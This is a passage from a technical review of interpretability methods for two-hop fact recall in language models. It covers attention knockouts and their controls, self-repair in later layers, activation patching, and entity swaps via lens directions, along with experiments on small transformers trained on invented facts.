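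Blocking the first token affected the original knockout results, because some of the prompts began with the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open and blocked only the rest of the subject or relation, the largest drop in the answer's probability from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation words around layers 5 to 20 had lowered the answer's probability by about 20%, but now lowered it by less than 5%. The two peaks remained, so the main conclusion still held, but the smaller effects across many layers came mostly from the first token.

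The source entity, "Imagine", appears late in the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" but comes first in "Imagine's performer's spouse is". In the second prompt, blocking attention to the title could have a large effect because of the title's position rather than its meaning. Adding a start-of-text marker and leaving attention to it unblocked in every run reduces this risk.

Controls should also block other connections, since a knockout can cause damage just by disturbing the computation. *Deneb-Vritra* blocks several kinds of connection in the same layers for this reason. In the running example, an experimenter could block t2 from reading a token that receives about as much total attention as the title. This would be a better control than blocking "of" or "the", which usually receive less attention and make the comparison too easy. If blocking the control token harms the answer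 equally, the damage is not specific to the song.

### Routes around the block

Blocking t2 from reading t1 closes only the direct route between them. In the running example, no token comes between "Imagine" and "is", so there is no indirect route. In "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper? Answer:", however, the question mark can read "Harper" at layer 20, and the final colon can read the question mark at layer 25. This route stays open even if the colon is blocked from reading "Harper" at every layer.

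To close this route, the experimenter can also block the question mark and "Answer" from attending to the name. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) does this in Qwen3-8B when testing whether a group of layers can copy an entity to the last position. It stops the surrounding tokens from attending to the entity so that they cannot pass it on in other layers.

The direct block measures how much the answer depends on one connection, while blocking all later positions from attending to the name measures how much the answer depends on any information that leaves the name at those layers. If the broader block has a large effect and the direct block has almost none, the information probably takes an indirect route or several routes at once.

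Information can also pass before the block begins. Geva and colleagues call this leakage and give it as a reason for blocking a range of layers. A block over layers 15 to 21 doesn't affect what t2 received at layer 14. It also doesn't stop t2 from attending to t1 again at layer 22, when the vector at t1 may still contain the same information.

### When later layers compensate

Even if a block removes something the model normally uses, later layers may make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using factual prompts in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers. They replaced one attention layer's output at the last position with the same layer's output on a different prompt. When they did this at layer 18 in one example, the attention update at layer 20 favoured the original answer more strongly than before.

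Some late MLP sublayers also changed. They normally lower the leading answer's score, but lowered it less when an earlier attention layer no longer supported that answer. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a contribution of 2 to the answer's logit would lower the final logit by only 0.6. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a part as unimportant because removing it has little effect.

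Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation after removing single attention heads in several families of models. It was incomplete on average and varied widely between prompts, and sometimes the prediction even improved. They traced part of it to normalisation. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes by which the model divides the final vector before and after the intervention, and $D$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to the answer, then without any response from later layers

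$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,D.$$

Suppose the answer's logit is 15 and removing a head takes away 0.5. If the final vector also shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the change is

$$0.02 \times 15 + 1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.21.$$

A 2% difference in size hides more than half of the loss, even though no other part of the model has changed its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for around 30% of the compensation they measured.

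Both studies replaced the outputs of whole layers or heads, so their figures don't apply directly to blocking a single connection. Still, their results are a reason to repeat the logit lens readings at t2 with the block in place. If the updates above the blocked layers favour "Yoko Ono" more than they do without the block, the block has a larger immediate effect than the final answer shows.

Blocking attention can also make an effect look too large. It forces the model into states that ordinary text might never produce, so later layers may fail because their input is unusual rather than because they lack information about the song. One alternative is to replace the information instead of removing it. McGrath and colleagues replaced it with outputs from other prompts, which are realistic vectors but carry information of their own. *All for One* uses an ablation that withholds only the information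 specific to the current input.

### A drop does not show what moved

Suppose a block over layers 12 to 16 makes the answer wrong, blocking other tokens does not, and no indirect route exists. The experimenter has learned that t2 needed information from "Imagine" at those layers. That information could have been the singer, the title or even Ono, if the model had already found her at t1, because the block would produce a wrong answer in all three cases.

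In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B an image of a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked "What is the letter inside the star?". They found 16 attention heads that carry information from the text to the final colon, where the model answers. When they blocked these heads from reading the text tokens, the model kept its answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads from the same layers.

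Gandikota and colleagues showed that the heads carry a pointer to the right panel rather than the letter itself, and that the model reads the letter from the image afterwards. They copied internal vectors between runs with different pictures, choosing each pair so that a copied letter, a copied pointer and a copied request would lead to different answers. Knockout alone could not have distinguished these three possibilities.

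A token may even matter without supplying any content. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* found that the words around an entity help the model copy it by guiding attention to it, not by storing information about it. In a two-hop query, blocking a relation word could therefore stop t2 from attending to the title, even if the word carries no information about Lennon.

Attention can also change information while moving it. Geva and colleagues' ranks suggest that a head can extract an attribute from a subject's representation. If a head at t2 reads a vector that encodes Lennon and its output favours "Ono", the head has done the second hop during the transfer. Lennon would then be essential to the computation without being decodable at t2.

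Biran and colleagues' other two methods narrow the possibilities somewhat. If "John" is the top token in an attention update at t2, a head probably copied the name there or retrieved it in the process of moving information. But they also counted MLP updates, which could equally mean that the title had arrived and the singer was retrieved at t2. A Patchscopes hit at t2 has the same ambiguity.

In the correct group of every model, Patchscopes first recovered the bridge entity at t1 in an earlier layer, on average, than the first detected transfer. For Llama 2 7B, the mean layers were 8.9 and 12.8. This order is consistent with the model identifying Lennon at t1 and then transferring that information. But the two averages cover different sets of queries, because Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity at t1 in only 56% of queries. Comparing the two layers within each query would be a stronger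 check, but even if Lennon appeared first, the information transferred from t1 might still be only the title.

### From layers to single heads

The blocks described so far mostly apply to all the heads in a layer, although only a few may matter. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual heads that carry the bridge entity towards the answer. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which have 5,120 heads each, on questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They extended Biran and colleagues' dataset to these five languages and, in each language, kept only the questions where the model recalled both facts and failed both damaged prompts.

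Removing every head in turn would take thousands of runs per question. Kim and colleagues instead imagined multiplying each head's output by a number that normally equals 1, and calculated how strongly the model's error would respond to a small change in that number. One forward and one backward pass give this figure for every head. They measured it under three conditions, shown here for a question about the capital of Stephen Harper's country:

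- First hop: "What is the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?"
- Two-hop: "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?"
- Second hop: "What is the capital of Canada?"

A head that helps with chaining should matter in the first two conditions, where the model has to find Canada, but not in the third, where the question supplies it. If $I$ is a head's importance and $z$ rescales the values so that the conditions are comparable, the score is

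$$\mathrm{BRS} = z(I_{\text{first}}) + z(I_{\text{two}}) - z(I_{\text{second}}).$$

A head with rescaled values of 2, 2 and 0 scores 4, while a head that matters equally in every condition, with values of 2, 2 and 2, scores only 2. The sum enforces the logic only loosely, since a head with values of 0, 4 and 0 also scores 4 despite playing no special part in the first hop. In practice, ranking heads by the two-hop term alone gave almost the same order (rank correlation 0.962), though the other two terms made the final pool of candidates smaller.

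The contrast is also consistent with more than one role for a head. A head that helps identify Harper's country would matter in the first two conditions but not in the third, whether or not it then moves information about Canada to another position.

For the general pool, Kim and colleagues considered heads that ranked in the top 10% (Llama) or 13% (Qwen) in all five languages. From the remaining heads, they took the top 4% for each language as language-specific candidates. They kept a candidate only if replacing its output with its average over 450 correctly answered prompts made the correct answer less likely. They also checked the language-specific heads with Patchscopes.

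| Pool | Llama: scored | Llama: after ablation | Llama: final | Qwen: scored | Qwen: after ablation | Qwen: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 191 | 70 | 70 | 175 | 42 | 42 |
| Korean | 204 | 114 | 8 | 204 | 122 | 87 |
| Chinese | 204 | 115 | 11 | 204 | 93 | 38 |
| Japanese | 204 | 114 | 31 | 204 | 111 | 28 |
| Spanish | 204 | 120 | 9 | 204 | 107 | 31 |

Most of the general candidates failed the ablation step. One reason may be that the importance score ignores direction, so a head that pushes against the correct answer can score as highly as one that supports it. Other components could also compensate when a single head is removed, hiding its effect. Between 46% and 60% of the language-specific candidates passed, which is close to what one would expect if most of them had no real effect and the sign of the measured change was due to noise.

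A success on the Patchscopes check does not show that the chosen head encodes Canada, because the check reads the state of the whole layer, to which all 64 heads in the layer and every earlier layer have contributed. The check also required only one success across the trials. With at least three required, Llama's Korean pool fell from 8 heads to 1, and its Chinese and Spanish pools were empty. The check was not applied to the general heads, which had the largest effects in Llama.

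The evidence for the general pools comes from removing all their heads at once, which Kim and colleagues did on 100 correctly answered questions per language. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is higher when that answer is less probable, rose by 1.68 to 2.07 in Llama and by 0.84 to 1.15 in Qwen across the four languages other than English. Replacing an equal number of random heads in the same layers raised it by at most 0.053. For Korean questions in Llama, the rise of 2.07 means the typical probability of the correct answer fell from about 0.49 to 0.06.

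The language-specific pools had smaller effects, from 0.08 to 0.33 in Llama and from 0.50 to 0.93 in Qwen. The comparison with random heads is slightly biased in favour of all the pools, because only the pool heads had been selected for hurting performance when removed. Gandikota and colleagues took a useful precaution by choosing their heads on one set of examples, using a second to decide how many to keep, and reporting results on a third.

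Llama's heads clustered around layers 14 to 38 out of 80. Biran and colleagues detected transfers at a mean layer of 29.1 for correct queries in Llama 3 70B, which also has 80 layers. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies used quite different methods, but a 25-layer range is broad. Qwen's heads were concentrated higher, around layers 47 to 57.

Kim and colleagues also tried doubling the general heads' output instead of removing the heads. On questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, this produced the correct answer for 37% to 52% in Llama and 12% to 35% in Qwen, compared with averages of 10.2% and 5.4% for random heads. Doubling the output also lowered accuracy on questions that the models had been getting right, from 100% to 89.5% in Llama and 87.3% in Qwen.

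These results show that the general heads strongly influence two-hop answers, but they are weaker evidence that the heads serve chaining in particular, because the group ablation covered only two-hop questions. If removing the same heads also made the model fail one-hop questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?", a simpler explanation would be that they help the model recall facts of any kind.

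## Testing whether the model uses the bridge entity

Readouts and knockouts can't show whether a model uses John Lennon to find "Yoko Ono". An experimenter can test this by replacing the model's internal representation of Lennon with that of Beyoncé, without changing the prompt. If the model looks up the singer's spouse, its answer should change to "Jay-Z". Almost any damage to the model can make "Yoko Ono" less likely, but it would rarely produce "Jay-Z".

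### Copying a vector from another prompt

In activation patching, the new singer comes from a donor prompt, such as "The spouse of the performer of Halo is", which asks about a Beyoncé song. The experimenter copies the donor's vector at t1 into the original run at the same layer, then runs the later layers with the copied vector in place.

If the answer changes to "Jay-Z", the copied vector mattered, but it could have encoded the song, the singer or the spouse. A donor prompt that shares only the bridge entity can distinguish these possibilities. One such donor is "The birthplace of the founder of Parkwood Entertainment is", whose bridge entity is Beyoncé and whose answer is Houston.

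| What the later layers use from the copied vector | Expected answer to the spouse question |
|---|---|
| The answer to the donor prompt | "Houston" |
| Beyoncé | "Jay-Z" |
| Only the company | Something else |
| Nothing | "Yoko Ono" |

The layer affects how to interpret the result. If attention moves the singer to t2 at layer 14, a patch at t1 in layer 20 comes too late and the answer stays "Yoko Ono". A very early patch has the opposite problem, because the later layers may still work out Beyoncé from the company. (Back-patching, a variant used on failed queries, takes the donor vector from a later layer of the same prompt.)

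Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, used the second hop as the donor. For example, one two-hop question is about the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer, and its donor is about the home country of association football. They copied the output of one sublayer at a time from the donor run into the two-hop run. The copies that made the correct answer (here, England) much more likely came mainly from attention sublayers around layers 18 and 19.

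Since both prompts have the same answer, the copied output might contain "England" rather than football. Li and colleagues then edited the output matrix of the attention sublayer so that the two-hop prompt would produce the donor's output by itself. They report that the edit also improved answers to other two-hop questions with the same first hop. This suggests that the edit supplied the bridge entity, because a vector that carried only "England" would not help answer a different question about football.

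### Strengthening or removing the bridge entity

Instead of replacing a whole vector, an experimenter can make the bridge entity slightly stronger. Yang and colleagues did this with the prompt about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". They asked whether strengthening "Stevie" at t1 brings the model's answer closer to its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If $p_2$ and $p_1$ are the output distributions for the two-hop and one-hop prompts, their consistency score is

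$$C = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2,p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1,p_2), \qquad H(q,p) = -\sum_w p(w)\log q(w).$$

This comparison works even if the model gets the name of Wonder's mother wrong, as long as it gives the same wrong name for both prompts.

They then moved the vector $h$ at t1 a tiny distance in the direction that most increases the entity recall score $R$, and checked whether $C$ rose. By the chain rule, the rate of change is

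$$\left.\frac{dC}{d\alpha}\right|_{\alpha=0} = \nabla_h C \cdot \nabla_h R,$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The test therefore asks whether the two gradients point less than 90 degrees apart. In a randomly initialised model, this happened about half the time.

At the best layer in Llama 2 7B, consistency rose for 64% of prompts, compared with 65% in the 13B model and 61% in the 70B. The second hop therefore did not become more common with model size, although the first hop did. Ten of the 52 query types exceeded 80% at their own best layer in the 7B model, as did seven in the 13B and five in the 70B.

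The peak for the 7B model came at layer 30, the second-to-last layer. A change made there can reach t2 only through attention in the last layer, so that one layer would have to both move the information about the singer to t2 and retrieve his mother's name. This is hard to reconcile with a pathway in which the second hop takes several layers.

Yang and colleagues also counted how often a prompt passed the tests for both hops. With entity substitution as the first-hop test, the highest share for the 7B model was 46%, compared with 25% by chance. If the two tests were independent, their best separate rates, 0.71 and 0.64, would give a share of about 45%. The comparison is rough because the peaks fall in neighbouring layers, but it offers little evidence that prompts that pass one test are more likely to pass the other.

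The consistency score can also rise when the two distributions become less alike. Suppose the one-hop prompt gives two names probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the two-hop prompt gives the same probabilities, the score is −0.673, but if it gives 0.7 and 0.3, the score rises to −0.664. A change that only makes the model more confident in its leading answer can therefore be mistaken for evidence of a second hop.

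Li and colleagues tried the opposite intervention and removed the bridge entity from the residual stream at t2. They read the vector with the logit lens, lowered the scores of the bridge entity's tokens to the lowest score in the vocabulary, and kept all the other scores as they were. They then looked for a vector that would produce these new scores. With $v$ and $v^*$ as the old and new lists of scores, and $W_U^{+}$ as the pseudoinverse of the unembedding matrix, the new vector is

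$$h^* = h + W_U^{+}(v^* - v).$$

They measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct answer at each layer, and concluded that the bridge entity's appearance in the middle layers helps cause the correct answer. The layers where this had an effect were close to those they found by copying sublayer outputs.

The removal is only partial. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions per vector, so generally no vector produces exactly the requested scores, and the pseudoinverse gives the closest fit. When only one token's score is meant to change, this fit achieves on average 4,096/32,000, or about 13%, of the requested change. Trying to lower one score by 10 would lower it by about 1.3 and slightly change many others. If the model still gives the same answer after the removal, the vector may still contain the bridge entity.

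### Swapping two entities

Removing an entity predicts only that the answer will get worse. Swapping it for another entity predicts which answer will replace it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens for such swaps, since the lens assigns each token a direction in the residual stream at each layer. Let $v_s$ be the direction for the source token, such as "spider", and $v_t$ the direction for the target token, such as "ant". The experimenter puts them side by side in a matrix $V$, finds the amounts $c = (c_s, c_t)$ of each that best fit the vector $h$, and exchanges the two amounts:

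$$V = [\,v_s\;\;v_t\,], \qquad c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c).$$

For example, let $v_s = (1,0,0)$, $v_t = (1,1,0)$ and $h = (3,1,5)$. The first two coordinates of $h$ match those of $2v_s + 1v_t$, so $c = (2,1)$. Swapping the coefficients gives $1v_s + 2v_t$, and the new vector is $(3,2,5)$. The third coordinate doesn't change because it is zero in both $v_s$ and $v_t$.

Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler version:

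$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

The size of the change depends on how much more the vector contains of the source than of the target. If it contains equal amounts of both, the swap does nothing.

Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, which changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. They then ran the test on 50 two-hop prompts with known bridge entities, replacing each entity with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the new entity ranked first.

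| Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

This is much stronger evidence of chaining than a readout is, because the new answer depends on a fact about an entity that the prompt never describes. The difference between Haiku and the larger models is less certain, because with one trial per prompt it would amount to eight prompts.

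### Could the swap insert the answer directly?

The direction for "ant" might overlap with the direction for "6". The swap would then push the model towards 6 even if it never looked up how many legs an ant has.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the bridge entity works only by inserting a little of the answer. They compared it with swapping the answer directly, applying each swap over different ranges of layers. If so, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in depth, so the model seems to use the bridge entity before it has computed the answer. Because this is a median, the two swaps could still have taken effect at the same depth for some prompts.

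An arithmetic example supports the same conclusion. To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model can first find 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5 made it much more likely to answer 70 (63 + 7). Replacing 21 with 63 made it more likely to answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7). Both swaps inserted 63, so an answer already encoded in the direction for 63 cannot explain why the results differed.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the lens directions account for most of the bridge entity's effect. For each bridge entity in 90 two-hop prompts, they averaged the model's vectors over other prompts that implied the same entity with different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average across all the entities. This gave them a probe, which is a direction for the entity computed without the lens.

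They split each probe into two parts, one made from 25 lens directions and the other containing the remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. They then swapped entities using each part separately.

| What the experimenters swapped | Trials in which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| The two lens directions for the entities' names | 60% |
| The lens part of the probes | 61% |
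| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the entity's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The lens part was much smaller than the remainder but had more than twice the effect. The last row suggests that most of the remainder's effect was indirect. Changing the remainder probably led later layers to write the new entity along the lens directions, and holding those coordinates fixed prevented this. But holding them fixed also kept the original entity in place at every layer. The 6% figure therefore shows that the remainder rarely overrides the original entity, but the remainder might have a larger effect on its own.

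### When a swap fails

In 30% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the expected answer did not rank first. The model may have used a shortcut in some of these cases. But a swap to "ant" would also fail if the model had not learned how many legs an ant has, and any swap could fail if the lens direction did not match the direction the model uses.

Another set of swaps shows how much the strength of the original representation matters. Gurnee and colleagues used one-hop prompts that named an entity and asked for different facts about it, such as the capital, language and continent of France. Swapping France for China changed all three answers correctly. Swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and doubling the size of the change raised this to 101.

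At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. In most of the failures, the lens had detected the original entity only weakly. This is expected, because the swap formula makes only a small change when little of the source entity is present. Number words had the weakest representations. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens directions for their names. In most failed trials the original answer still ranked first, but the new one often appeared lower in the ranking, so recording its rank or probability would reveal partial effects.

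Names with several tokens cause another kind of failure. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, a model answered "Russian", and swapping the lens directions for the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then built a direction for each whole word. They averaged the model's vectors from just before the word appeared in many passages, subtracted the average for other words, and corrected for correlations between dimensions. Swapping these directions changed the answer to "German". In a test of 112 swaps, 59 of which involved multi-token names, the ordinary lens did much worse on those names, while the whole-word directions did not.

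A failed swap of "John" is therefore poor evidence that a model answers the running example by a shortcut. The experimenter should first check that the model can name the new singer's spouse, that Lennon appears clearly in the lens output, and that the same swap works on a one-hop question such as "The spouse of John Lennon is". If all three hold and the two-hop answer still doesn't change, a shortcut becomes more plausible.

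### Readable but unused information

The model may need an entity for one question but not for another. In the experiment with passages in an unnamed language, "Spanish" was readable in all four tasks, but swapping it for "French" changed the result in only two.

| Task | Original result | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" | "French" |
| Answer a question that depends on the language, such as the word for "hello" | "Hola" | "Bonjour" |
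| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | "Yes" | "Yes" |

In the last task, the passage was in Spanish with a French sentence inserted. If the model had compared the names of the two languages, the swap should have made them match and changed the answer to "No".

The experimenters swapped the language only at the question tokens. The passage still contained Spanish words with their original vectors, which the model could have used to continue it. So continuing the passage did not depend on the word "Spanish" being represented at the question tokens, but the model may have used the same representation elsewhere.

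In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues changed the vectors at every position. They gave a model passages with lines of a fixed width. When asked for the width of a line in one passage, the model answered 46, and swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this to 65. When asked for the first letter of the number, it answered F, and the swap changed this to S. But when the model continued the text, the same swap did not affect where it broke the lines. The lens showed no numbers during that task, even though the model still kept to the right width. Across 11 passages, the lens showed the number only when the model was asked a question that depended on it.

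The two experiments suggest a comparison for bridge entities. Lennon may be readable at the end of "Imagine" both in the spouse question and in the prompt "The number of letters in the title Imagine is". Replacing Lennon's representation with another singer's should change the first answer but not the second. If it changes both, the intervention is probably disrupting the model more generally.

### Controls for a swap

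One common control replaces the lens direction with a random one, but simply removing a random direction is too gentle. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is typically only 1/64 of its length. The component along "spider" may be much larger, so its removal could do more damage just because it changes the vector more. A fair control adds a random vector of the same length as the swap's change:

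$$\|h' - h\| = |c_s - c_t|\,\|v_t - v_s\|.$$

Even a large random change may have little effect if it lies in directions that later layers don't use. A stricter control therefore uses another entity from the same category. Gurnee and colleagues did this with sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. They then removed the lens direction for "France" in the earlier part of the range of layers where the lens works. This barely affected the first task, but it made the model about five times as likely to wrongly say "France" in the second. A change of equal size along the direction for another country had a much smaller effect.

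Someone who tried only the first task would have concluded that the model did not use France in those layers. Removing the same direction in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks, as expected if those later layers were preparing the word for output.

Swapping the bridge entity for another from the same category should sometimes leave the answer unchanged. A scorpion has eight legs, like a spider, so swapping "spider" for "scorpion" should still give 8, while swapping "spider" for "dog" should give 4. Testing several replacements like these separates a real lookup from general damage to the model's computation, which would not selectively preserve the answer for "scorpion".

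Most of the swaps described here covered every token position and a range of layers. They show that the model uses the bridge entity somewhere in that range, but not at which layer or token position. To find out, the experimenter has to repeat the swap one layer at a time, and separately at t1 and t2.

Gurnee and colleagues carried out such a layer sweep on Opus 4.5 with the arithmetic example. To change an intermediate value from 21 to 30, for example, they averaged the model's vectors over prompts with each value, subtracted the average for 21 from the average for 30, and added the difference at a single layer. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71 on their scale from 0 to 100. Changing 42 worked around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. The three values had appeared at the same depths under the Jacobian lens. Since they measured 25 evenly spaced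 layers, the first two peaks are only two measurements apart, but both methods give the same order.

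## Checks on small transformers trained on known facts

Training a small transformer from scratch on invented facts can rule out memorised answers, which filtering queries to a pretrained model can't fully do. This is because the experimenter writes every fact, decides which facts the model sees combined, and tests it on combinations left out of training. The same control makes such models useful for checking readouts and interventions against known facts.

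### A model that learns to chain some facts but not others

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each with its own token. They gave every entity 20 random relations, each leading to another random entity, which makes 40,000 facts. A two-hop query is three tokens, e1 r1 r2, and the model must output e3. The running example would be written "Imagine performer spouse".

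The training data stated all 40,000 facts individually. It also included two-hop examples, each chaining two facts from a subset of 38,000, called combined facts here (the usual term is in-distribution). The model saw the other 2,000, called standalone facts (out-of-distribution), only individually. One run used 7.2 two-hop examples per combined fact, or 273,600 in all, roughly 38% of the possible chains of combined facts.

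The model had eight layers. After about 14,000 training steps, it was over 99% accurate on the training data but at most 9.2% accurate on new chains of combined facts. Wang and colleagues kept training, and accuracy on these new chains approached 100% after around 50 times as many steps, or roughly 1,100 passes through the data. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. On chains of two standalone facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps, although the model had learned each fact separately.

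Wang and colleagues combined the logit lens with activation patching on 300 training examples, using a run with nine two-hop examples per fact. After grokking, the layer 5 state at r1 encoded the bridge entity, and the one at r2 still encoded the second relation. The layers above used both to find the answer.

Before grokking began, the bridge entity was already prominent at r1 in layer 5, but replacing that state had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew only during grokking. Someone using the logit lens alone would have found the bridge entity in a model that was still answering mostly from memory.

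The causal mask helps explain this, because it prevents the state at "performer" from depending on the word "spouse" after it. "Imagine performer" is also a training prompt, with "John Lennon" as its answer, so a model that has learned this fact must make Lennon readable at "performer" by the last layer, whether or not it uses him for the second hop. The result is informative because he is readable by layer 5, which leaves the model three layers to find his spouse.

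### Why the second fact needs another copy

Wang and colleagues attribute grokking to the difference in how much the model must store to memorise answers and to chain facts. Memorising everything in the run above requires storing 313,600 separate items. Chaining requires at most 80,000, with each fact stored once in the lower layers for the first hop and again in the upper layers for the second. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favours the solution that stores less, and increasing it made grokking faster. With 18 two-hop examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new chains before it had finished fitting the training data.

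This account also explains the failure on standalone facts. Training never used them as a second hop, so it did not push the model to store them in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues found that layer 5 encoded the bridge entity and the second relation on failing queries just as it did on successful ones.

Two further experiments support the explanation. When the first four layers and the last four shared weights, the upper layers had access to every fact, and the model eventually learned to chain standalone facts too. In another task, the model compared the values of two entities, such as their ages. It could look up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, so it didn't need a second copy of them in the upper layers. It succeeded with standalone facts even without shared weights.

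### Chains of up to four facts

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* tests whether the same layered order appears in longer chains. The experimenters divided 500 people into five groups of 100 and linked each person to people in the next group through 20 relations such as "instructor". They trained a 12-layer transformer on all these facts and a sample of questions, then tested it on held-out questions. They did not deliberately exclude any facts from the training questions, so the test covers only new combinations of facts.

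For the four-hop model, they trained linear probes to identify the entity at each hop from the model's vectors. Each probe chose among 100 people, so guessing would give 1% accuracy. The probes consistently recovered all four entities only at the final token, a space after "Answer:". Someone who read only t1, the end of the person's name, could easily have missed most of the chain.

The experimenters then patched the vector at the final token, using donor questions that differed in the entity at just one hop. Suppose two questions differ in the first entity but have the same second, third and fourth entities. Patching should have little effect before the vector contains the first entity. It should also have little effect after the model has computed the second, because both questions share it. The layers with a large effect are those where the vector contains the first entity but the model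 has not yet computed the second.

For the first entity, the effect was strongest in layer 1. For the second, it was mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the later entities mattered in progressively deeper layers. (Whether pretrained models keep to this order is a separate question.)

Accuracy in shallower models agrees with this picture. The table shows results for a smaller set of 250 people and ten relations.

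| Chain length | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Longer chains also required more training questions. With 500 people, 20,000 questions were enough for two hops, but three hops took 200,000 and four took 2 million. With 1 million four-hop questions, accuracy was 6.3%, so there would have been no working four-hop mechanism to locate. Teaching shorter chains first reduced the four-hop requirement to 100,000.

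### Finding which hop fails

Wang and colleagues tested standalone facts only in pairs, so their results do not show whether the first or second hop causes the failure. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of data and model but also paired each standalone fact with a combined one. The last column of the table gives results for a version whose lower and upper four layers share weights.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Shared weights |
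|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | 100% | 100% |
| Standalone | Combined | Over 80% | 97% |
| Combined | Standalone | About 0% | 97% |
| Standalone | Standalone | About 0% | 84% |

The ordinary model fails only when the second fact is standalone. Sharing weights largely solves this problem. The exact gain is uncertain because, for a standalone first fact, the table gives 97% and 84% but an appendix gives 80% and 60%.

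Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the second hop begins. They could read the bridge entity at r1 by layer 5. Starting at layer 6, the probability of the relation's own token at r2 fell and the probability of the answer rose.

The test replaced the layer-5 state at r1 with the state from another fact that ends in the same entity. In the running example, the state from "Julian Lennon, father" would replace the one from "Imagine performer". The answer should still be "Yoko Ono" if both states represent John Lennon in the same way. To make sure the answer was not already stored at r2, the test also replaced the state there with one from a query that had the same relation but a different answer.

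Early in training, these replacements usually failed. States from combined facts began to work at about the time the model learned new chains of combined facts. States from standalone facts began to work later, as accuracy rose on chains that start with a standalone fact. Replacing the state with random noise lowered performance, so the model was using that position. By the end of training, the layer-5 state from a standalone fact could therefore support a second hop if the second fact was a combined one.

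Attention knockout gave the same boundary between lower and upper layers. Blocking r2 from reading r1 in layers 6 to 8 reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero, while blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect. For single facts, blocking attention to the entity mattered in the lower layers but made little difference in layers 6 to 8, because the answer had already formed before layer 6 and the upper layers had nothing left to retrieve. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced the final state almost perfectly for single facts but did noticeably worse for two-hop queries.

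Learning a standalone fact thus does not train the upper layers to apply it to a bridge entity. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained layers 6 to 8 further on standalone facts, using layer-5 states for the entity and the relation as input instead of tokens. Accuracy improved substantially on chains whose second fact was standalone, even though the extra examples contained no two-hop queries. This is good evidence that the layer-5 states were adequate and that the upper layers lacked the fact.

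### When a readable entity does not work as input

Even if the logit lens decodes a hidden state as "Lennon", the model may not be able to use that state in place of the word "Lennon". Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tested this in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They gave a small GPT-2 model the prompt e1 r1, saved the states at r1 from different layers, and inserted them at the position of e2 in the prompt e2 r2. In the running example, the state at "performer" in "Imagine performer" would replace the one at "Lennon" in "Lennon spouse". On unfamiliar combinations, the model completely failed to give the answer.

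The failure is more surprising because this model uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. To output Lennon's name for "Imagine performer", its final state must match his input vector better than any other entity's. But the lens measures only how strongly a state points in the direction of that vector. Later layers may depend on other components, which can differ completely between the final state and Lennon's input vector.

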